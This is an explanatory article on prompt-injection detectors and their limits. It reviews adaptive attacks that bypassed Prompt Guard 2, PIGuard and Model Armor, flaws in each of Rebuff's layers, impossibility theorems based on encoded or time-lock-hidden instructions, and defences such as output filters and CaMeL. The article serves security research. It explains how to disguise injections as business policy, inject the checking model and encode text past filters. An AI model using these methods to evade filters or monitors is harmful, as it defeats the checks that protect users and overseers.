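Detectors can also learn accidental associations from their training data. *EchoGram* (Schulz and Yeung, 2025) showed that short, often meaningless strings can exploit these associations to make a detector classify an attack as benign or a harmless prompt as an attack.

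### Instructions that look like ordinary business text

An attacker can also use normal spelling and disguise the injection as ordinary office correspondence. A message to the email assistant might present forwarding a file as a routine step in company procedure. The main model can read the message, which contains none of the phrases that detectors associate with attacks.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences with adaptive attacks, which are revised against a particular defence until they work. Four were detectors: Protect AI's version 2, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model, PIGuard, and Google's closed service Model Armor. The researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. A language model wrote an injection, received feedback on how the agent and the detector responded, and tried again, up to 800 times.

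An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's task with the detector in place, so it had to both get past the detector and manipulate the agent. In the table, the first three columns of figures are for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the last is for agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Detector | Legitimate tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded | Adaptive attack succeeded, GPT-5 Mini |
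|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI version 2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

With GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attacks succeeded as often against Prompt Guard 2 as they did with no detector. They succeeded even more often against Protect AI's detector, but this doesn't mean the detector helped attackers. Nasr and colleagues left out some tasks for this detector because it had mistaken the secret the attacker wanted for an attack and removed it.

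PIGuard resisted attacks best, but the agent completed only about half as many legitimate tasks with it in place. Nasr and colleagues doubt that it would still resist attacks if its developers tuned it to an acceptable false positive rate.

The detectors did make attacks a little harder. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the median number of attempts before the first success was 13 without a detector, 21 with Prompt Guard 2, 30 with Protect AI's detector and 46 with PIGuard. These medians exclude cases where the attack never succeeded.

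Prompt Guard 2 also did much worse against the fixed attack here than in Meta's own evaluation. It reduced the attack success rate only from 30% to 26%, while Meta reported that it stopped 81.2% of attacks in AgentDojo. Meta had chosen the threshold to suit the test, which may explain part of the difference.

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's task as company policy or as a step the agent had to complete before helping the user. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors could not flag such text without raising many more false alarms. Meta had in effect conceded this when it narrowed Prompt Guard 2's scope. The 12 defences did not include AlignmentCheck, the LlamaFirewall component meant to catch subtler injections.

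Protect AI released version 2 of its classifier well before these tests. Its developers are unlikely to respond through LLM Guard, whose repository became read-only on July 9, 2026, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, a guide from the software vendor Grepture.

### How realistic is the attacker?

The automated attacker in these tests received the detector's score after every attempt. This is realistic for Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier, because anyone can download the weights and test drafts without alerting the intended victim. When Meta released version 1 of Prompt Guard, it warned that the model was "not immune to adaptive attacks" and that open release would help people construct them. To test drafts against a closed service, an attacker would need an account or some other way to submit text.

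The attacker also saw how the agent responded. A stranger who emails someone's assistant usually cannot see its responses, and may not know which main model or detector it uses. The stranger could rehearse on a copy built from guesses, but the final attack might then fail. A developer can make rehearsal less reliable by fine-tuning the detector on the application's own data, which Meta recommends in its *Prompt Guard* documentation to improve accuracy. The detector in use would then no longer match the published weights, although the success of word rankings across detectors suggests that some attacks would still work.

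Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants could watch the agent's actions, but nobody told them that a detector might be present. Collectively, they succeeded in every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the automated attack also attempted. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of those. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people could try each scenario while the automated attack had a single run. Still, the competition shows that attackers do not need to see a detector's score.

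Most individual submissions failed. Against an agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% succeeded without a detector and 23.8% with Prompt Guard 2. The detector probably did not cause the increase. Both challenges used the same tasks, so participants could reuse what had worked, and the prizes for short attacks encouraged them to keep refining successful ones.

The choice of main model made a larger difference. In the challenge that tested Protect AI's detector, the attack success rate against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0% with or without the detector. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning enabled, it was 12.8% without the detector and 32.5% with it. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

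### What each of Rebuff's layers misses

Gakh and Bahsi tested each of Rebuff's four layers on 1,000 benign prompts and on their 11,000 attempts to extract a system prompt, all of which had worked on an assistant running on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The heuristics compare the text with a list of known attack phrases. They raised no false alarms but caught only 33% of the attacks. They missed any attack that used an unlisted verb to tell the model to ignore its instructions.

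The search over stored attacks did better. Rebuff does not come with a recommended collection of attacks, so Gakh and Bahsi loaded a public one and adjusted the threshold. The search then caught 87.5% of the attacks and flagged 0.7% of benign prompts. It was weaker against unfamiliar attacks, catching 91.4% of plain requests for the system prompt but only 71.8% of those written with look-alike characters. After Gakh and Bahsi added disguised examples to the database, it caught 99.7% of the disguised requests.

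The language-model check has a more basic flaw. The checking model has to read the attacker's text, so an injection can target it too. Some of the test attacks did this by accident, and GPT-3.5 Turbo obeyed them instead of returning a score. Gakh and Bahsi then wrote attacks that made the checking model rate a harmless text instead of the malicious one. These also worked when GPT-4o did the checking, and the main model still revealed its instructions. They tested this by hand and give no success rate. They recommend cleaning the text before inserting it into the checking model's prompt.

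Even without such tricks, the check either missed many attacks or flagged many benign prompts, depending on the model it used. At Rebuff's default threshold, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 88.5% of the attacks but flagged 48.8% of benign prompts, which may help explain the high false positive rate that Palit and Woods found. GPT-4o flagged no benign prompts at that threshold but caught only 63.8% of the attacks.

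With Rebuff's default settings, the canary word detected only 0% to 1% of the leaks, depending on the type of attack. The main model repeated its instructions but left out the canary, apparently because it did not treat the random string as part of them. This also undermines Rebuff's learning loop, which depends on canary leaks.

Gakh and Bahsi added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model when to include the canary, and detection rose to between 41% and 94%. The improved version still searches the answer for an exact string, so it can miss a leak if the attacker gets the model to encode its answer.

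Rebuff's four layers together caught 98.1% of the attacks and flagged 3.4% of benign prompts. The researchers got this result only after replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o, changing thresholds and repairing the canary check, so Rebuff as released would have done worse. The attacks were also dated, since only about 2% worked when GPT-4o was the main model. There seems to be no published measurement of how often adaptive attacks get past all four layers.

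Gakh and Bahsi reported the flaws to Rebuff's developers on GitHub and by email and received no reply.

### Lakera Guard

Nobody seems to have published the rate at which adaptive attacks bypass Lakera Guard, either. Palit and Woods found that it missed about half of their attacks, but those attacks were fixed, not adapted to the detector. Schulz and Yeung flipped the verdicts of a commercial detector but did not name it, so their result is not evidence about Lakera Guard in particular.

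A closed service such as Lakera Guard is harder to test from outside because researchers cannot examine its weights or calculate how each word affects the result. According to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Lakera Guard*, the service returns a verdict on whether it flagged the text and a breakdown by detector. A yes-or-no answer gives an attacker less guidance than a precise score, because it doesn't show whether a rewrite came closer to passing.

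Unless the customer hosts a copy, every query also goes through the company's servers, so the company could notice a long series of similar attempts and block the account or train its detector on those attempts. Results are also hard to reproduce because settings differ between customers and the service keeps changing.

These obstacles slow down real attackers as well as researchers, but attacks on Model Armor, another closed service, still succeeded 90% of the time. The lack of a figure for Lakera Guard is therefore not evidence that it would do better.

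## Can detection by probability ever solve prompt injection?

Four arguments support the conclusion that no detector that scores text can guarantee to catch every injection. The high bypass rates alone could mean only that today's detectors are immature. Replies to the four arguments mostly support a weaker claim, that detectors make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

### Instructions and data in one stream

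Web developers once had a similar problem with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a form field meant for, say, a customer's name. A carelessly written program pastes that text into its own command, and the database runs both. Parameterized queries stop this without anyone having to recognize the attack. The program sends the command with a gap where the name goes and supplies the name separately. The database fixes the structure of the command before filling the gap, so nothing typed into the field can become part of the command.

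A language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence, with no built-in separation between instructions and data. A developer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but training only makes the model likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it.

Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection in September 2022, compared it to SQL injection from the start. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre revisited the comparison in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The centre argues that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, so developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection. It advises them to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead.

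This argument rules out one kind of fix, but it doesn't show that detection fails. Spam has no distinctive syntax either, and filters still remove most of it. AI companies can also train models to rank instructions by source, so that a system prompt outweighs an email. Both methods work only most of the time, so their usefulness depends on what an attacker can do when they fail.

### An attacker can keep trying

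Meta's figure of 97.5% recall for the larger Prompt Guard 2 model implies a miss rate of 2.5%. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, each with an independent 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is:

$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^{100} \approx 0.92$$

To keep that chance below 1%, the detector's miss rate would have to be about 0.01%.

The formula assumes independent attempts, which are rare in practice. A classifier gives the same text the same score every time, so sending one email 100 times leaves the chance of getting past it at 2.5%. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to pass than the first. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks of this kind, which beat Prompt Guard 2 up to 94% of the time. The 2.5% is also an average over the attacks in Meta's test set, and an attacker can stick to the kinds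 that the detector misses.

Short tests can hide failures that appear in longer ones. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) used an automated attacker that tried to extract three secrets from a system prompt, with ten attempts per round. One defence put security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt. In the first 25 rounds it leaked in only 0.4% of attempts, and the worst leak was a fragment of the instructions. In a longer run it had a near-total leak at round 277. The defence most like a detector, a set of text patterns backed by a language model that screened inputs, was the first to fail, at round 39.

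Willison made the same point in his September 2022 blog post *You can't solve AI security problems with more AI*. He argued that developers cannot know whether an AI-based filter is completely reliable, because nobody fully understands how the model will treat unfamiliar input. By contrast, a developer who finds a SQL injection mistake can correct it and be confident the fix works.

In a December 2025 post about ChatGPT Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and said it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. This claim covers prompt injection as a whole, not just detectors. OpenAI still expected to reduce the risk, partly by training the agent against attacks that an automated attacker had found.

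Meta defends detectors on the grounds that they stop common attacks and force an attacker to beat both the detector and the main model. If the main model follows one in ten of the injections that pass the detector, the chance of success per attempt falls from 2.5% to 0.25%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts falls from 92% to 22%. However, the two defences are not fully independent. For example, when an instruction is disguised as company policy, the detector is more likely to miss it and the main model is more likely to follow it.

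Failed attempts also help the defender. At a 2.5% pass rate, an attacker needs 40 attempts on average, and a run of flagged emails from one stranger is a warning. Detector makers can then retrain on the attacks they see, though this protects later targets better than the first one. But attackers who test their attacks on a downloaded copy of the detector don't reveal their failures to anyone.

### The same sentence can be a request or an attack

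A request to send a contract may be routine from the user's manager but attempted theft from a stranger, and a detector that sees only the text can't tell the two apart. More training data can't fix this problem, which led Meta to drop the injection label used in the first Prompt Guard.

The natural reply is to give the detector more context. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with signals from inside the main model. As a language model processes a token, it assigns attention weights, numbers that determine how much it draws on each earlier token. AlignSentinel collects the weights that link every token of an incoming text to every token of the higher-priority instruction, which is the user's request if the text is an email, or the system prompt if the text is a message from the user.

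A small classifier then sorts the text into one of three classes: text with an instruction that conflicts with the higher-priority one, text with an instruction consistent with it, and text with no relevant instruction. The second class is the important addition because some instructions serve the user's purpose, such as a grammar tool's advice to a writing assistant to simplify a sentence. In the examples that Jia and colleagues examined, attention from the text to the higher-priority instruction was lower for conflicting texts than for the other two kinds.

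They tested the method on a benchmark they had generated with GPT-4o, covering eight areas such as shopping and coding. With Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as the main model, the better of AlignSentinel's two versions had error rates of 0% to 1% in every area. Prompt Guard 2 missed 70% to 100% of the indirect injections, although many of these fall outside its narrow definition of an attack. On IHEval, an outside benchmark, AlignSentinel made almost no errors on tool outputs but missed 4% to 10% of the user messages that broke the system prompt's rules.

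Jia and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, revising injections both to evade the detector and to make the main model give the attacker's chosen answer. Before the revisions, AlignSentinel caught every injection, and the injections worked on 41% to 49% of attempts against three undefended models. Afterwards it missed 5% to 8%, so at most 8% could have both evaded it and worked. The revised injections worked on only 17% to 20% of attempts even without a detector, so changes that helped an injection evade detection tended to weaken it.

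This is better evidence than most detectors have, but the test was mild. It allowed 50 optimization steps per injection and used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than leading ones. AlignSentinel also flagged 3% to 15% of benign inputs in this test, which is too many for most products.

The method also needs the main model's attention weights, which developers using a closed model usually can't see. And it doesn't establish who wrote the text it compares with the user's request. If the user asks the assistant to handle everything in the inbox, a stranger's emailed request to send a contract may look consistent with that.

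### Content that only the main model can decode

A detector has to run quickly and use little compute, so it is usually far weaker than the model it protects. An attacker can therefore try to hide an instruction in a form that the main model can decode but the detector cannot. Two groups have proved theorems based on versions of this idea.

The first result, from *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023), concerns a model's answers. It assumes that a user can ask the model to encode its answer with any reversible code. For any forbidden text and any harmless-looking text, some code turns the first into the second. A filter that doesn't know which code was used therefore can't rule out that a harmless-looking answer is an encoded forbidden one. It would have to block every answer to be certain of blocking all forbidden content.

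The proof makes no cryptographic assumptions and requires only that the model can encode text in whatever way the user describes. Models sometimes fail to do this unaided but can often do it with a programming tool. The result applies to checks on outputs, such as Rebuff's search for its canary word, but Glukhov and colleagues say it doesn't establish the same for inputs. They connect input filtering to Rice's theorem, by which no general procedure can determine what every possible program will do, but acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The proof also applies only when a filter must be certain. If some errors are acceptable, it is reasonable to assume that most ordinary-looking answers are not coded messages.

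The second result does cover inputs. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. The classic puzzle asks for:

$$f(n, r) = r^{(2^t)} \bmod n$$

Here $n$ is the product of two large secret primes, $p$ and $q$, and $r$ is a random number. Without the primes, the only known way to find the answer is to square $r$ $t$ times in a row, and extra processors don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut by replacing the huge exponent $2^t$ with its remainder after division by $(p-1)(q-1)$.

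The attacker encrypts an instruction with a key derived from the answer to a puzzle. Language models use random numbers to choose among plausible next words. To hide the encrypted puzzle, the attacker substitutes it for those numbers, and the model produces ordinary-looking text with the puzzle hidden in its word choices. A main model built for the purpose can recover the numbers, solve the puzzle and obey the instruction.

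The theorem applies to any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts. For each such source, there is a main model and a way of generating malicious prompts for it that no filter much faster than the model can tell apart from the innocent ones. A companion theorem covers output filters, even ones slower than the main model, but only where judging whether an answer is harmful may take more computation than either the filter or the model has.

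### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

The main theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the version published at the ICLR conference, also assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and uses them to make the puzzle look random. Both assumptions are unproven, like most in cryptography.

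The classic puzzle is less secure now than when the theorem appeared. It uses the same kind of number as RSA, a widely used encryption method, and anyone who can factor that number can take the creator's shortcut. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but they withheld the details. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*).

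If so, this puzzle may fail, but only against a filter that can factor the number within its time limit. For a classifier such as Prompt Guard, that limit is a fraction of a second.

The theorem doesn't depend on this one puzzle. Ball and colleagues cite newer puzzles based on a version of "learning with errors", a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, some of which rely on related lattice problems. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that separate research by Anthropic slightly weakened the mathematics behind two of those standards. As of early December 2026, the theorem's general assumptions therefore still stand, but its best-known construction is in doubt.

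Ball and colleagues also prove variants in which the main model cooperates with the attacker. If the two share a secret key, the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, and hiding a single prompt requires no unproven assumption. If the model instead publishes a key that anyone can use, the proof requires public-key encryption. These variants hold even for filters with more computing power than the main model, but companies rarely deploy models that share keys with attackers.

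### How far do the theorems reach?

Prompt Guard and Protect AI's classifier are much faster than the models they protect, as the proof requires. The proof's main model is far less realistic, because it searches the word choices of its input for puzzles and follows what it finds, which no ordinary email assistant does.

Ball and colleagues respond that an outside filter should work for every model regardless of its internals, so one model that defeats it is enough to make their case. This is a good argument against a regulator relying on filters for models it cannot inspect, but it matters less to a company protecting a model it has tested. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the results by suggesting that they hold for any filter-based system, because the theorem shows only that some models defeat such filters.

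Practical attacks can use simple codes instead of puzzles. Ball and colleagues tried this with 1,097 jailbreaks and two filters for harmful content. Meta's Llama Guard let through 34% of the jailbreaks in plain text and 66% to 88% in encoded form, depending on the code. Encoding made less difference with Google's ShieldGemma, which let through 79% in plain text and 78% to 92% in encoded form. These figures measure only evasion, and neither filter is an injection detector.

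Unlike the hidden puzzle, an encoded message usually looks odd and comes with a request to decode it. A detector can learn to flag both the odd text and the request, but it will then raise false alarms when programmers paste in encoded data. A developer could also use a detector as capable as the main model. But this gives up the time and money that a less capable detector saves, and Ball and colleagues ask how the developer would then make sure the filter itself was safe. This is a practical concern, because Rebuff's checking model obeyed some of the attacks it was supposed to rate. AlignSentinel avoids the theorem's premise by looking inside the main model, but Jia and colleagues didn't report a test on encoded instructions.

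### Limiting what an injected model can do

Glukhov and colleagues concluded that developers should treat filtering as a security problem and use standard tools such as access controls. Developers who use these defences assume that some injections will reach the main model, and limit the damage those injections can do.

The simplest is a fixed rule on outputs. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for Swept AI, a company that sells security testing, compared nine configurations on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, including one with no defence. Five relied on a single measure other than output filtering, such as security rules in the prompt or a screen on inputs, and all five eventually suffered a near-total leak. The two that included an output filter never leaked. The filter is ordinary application code that blocks any answer containing text from the system prompt, so an attacker can't use a prompt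 to talk it into an exception. The paper reports no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks it describes would total 30,000.

The result is weaker than it sounds, because the filter and the scoring used nearly the same test. The scoring counted a leak only if the answer contained a secret, the assistant's name or a long phrase from the prompt word for word, and the filter blocked answers that contained any of these. If the model had encoded a secret, as Glukhov and colleagues' argument suggests it could, both the filter and the scoring would have missed it. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

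The ninth configuration combined every defence except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, but its worst score was 0.10, and revealing a single secret would have scored 0.30. Layered defences that rely partly on the model's own behaviour therefore also kept the secrets safe, at least for the length of the test.

An output filter works for secrets because the developer can list them in advance, but there is no such list for harmful actions. If an injection makes an email assistant forward a contract to a stranger, the command may contain only a file name and an address, both of which could appear in a legitimate request. The study didn't test such actions or any indirect injections.

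*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which defends the actions an assistant takes. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in his last email. One language model receives only this request and turns it into a short program: find Bob's last email, extract the document's name, fetch the document and send it to Bob. A second model reads the email and extracts the name, but has no access to tools. An injection in the email can make the second model extract the wrong name, but it can't add a step to the program.

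An injection could still supply the name of a confidential file. CaMeL therefore records where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks these records against security policies before every action. If Bob isn't allowed to see the file, the system can block the email or ask the user to confirm. The policies are fixed rules, so if they are correct, rewording the injection doesn't help an attacker.

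In AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who see too many confirmation requests may approve them without reading. CaMeL works poorly when the user wants the assistant to act on whatever an email says, because the program must be written before any model reads the email. It also doesn't protect the content of a summary. An injected email could still make the second model open the summary with a fact about penguins, because that changes no action and breaks no rule about who may see what.
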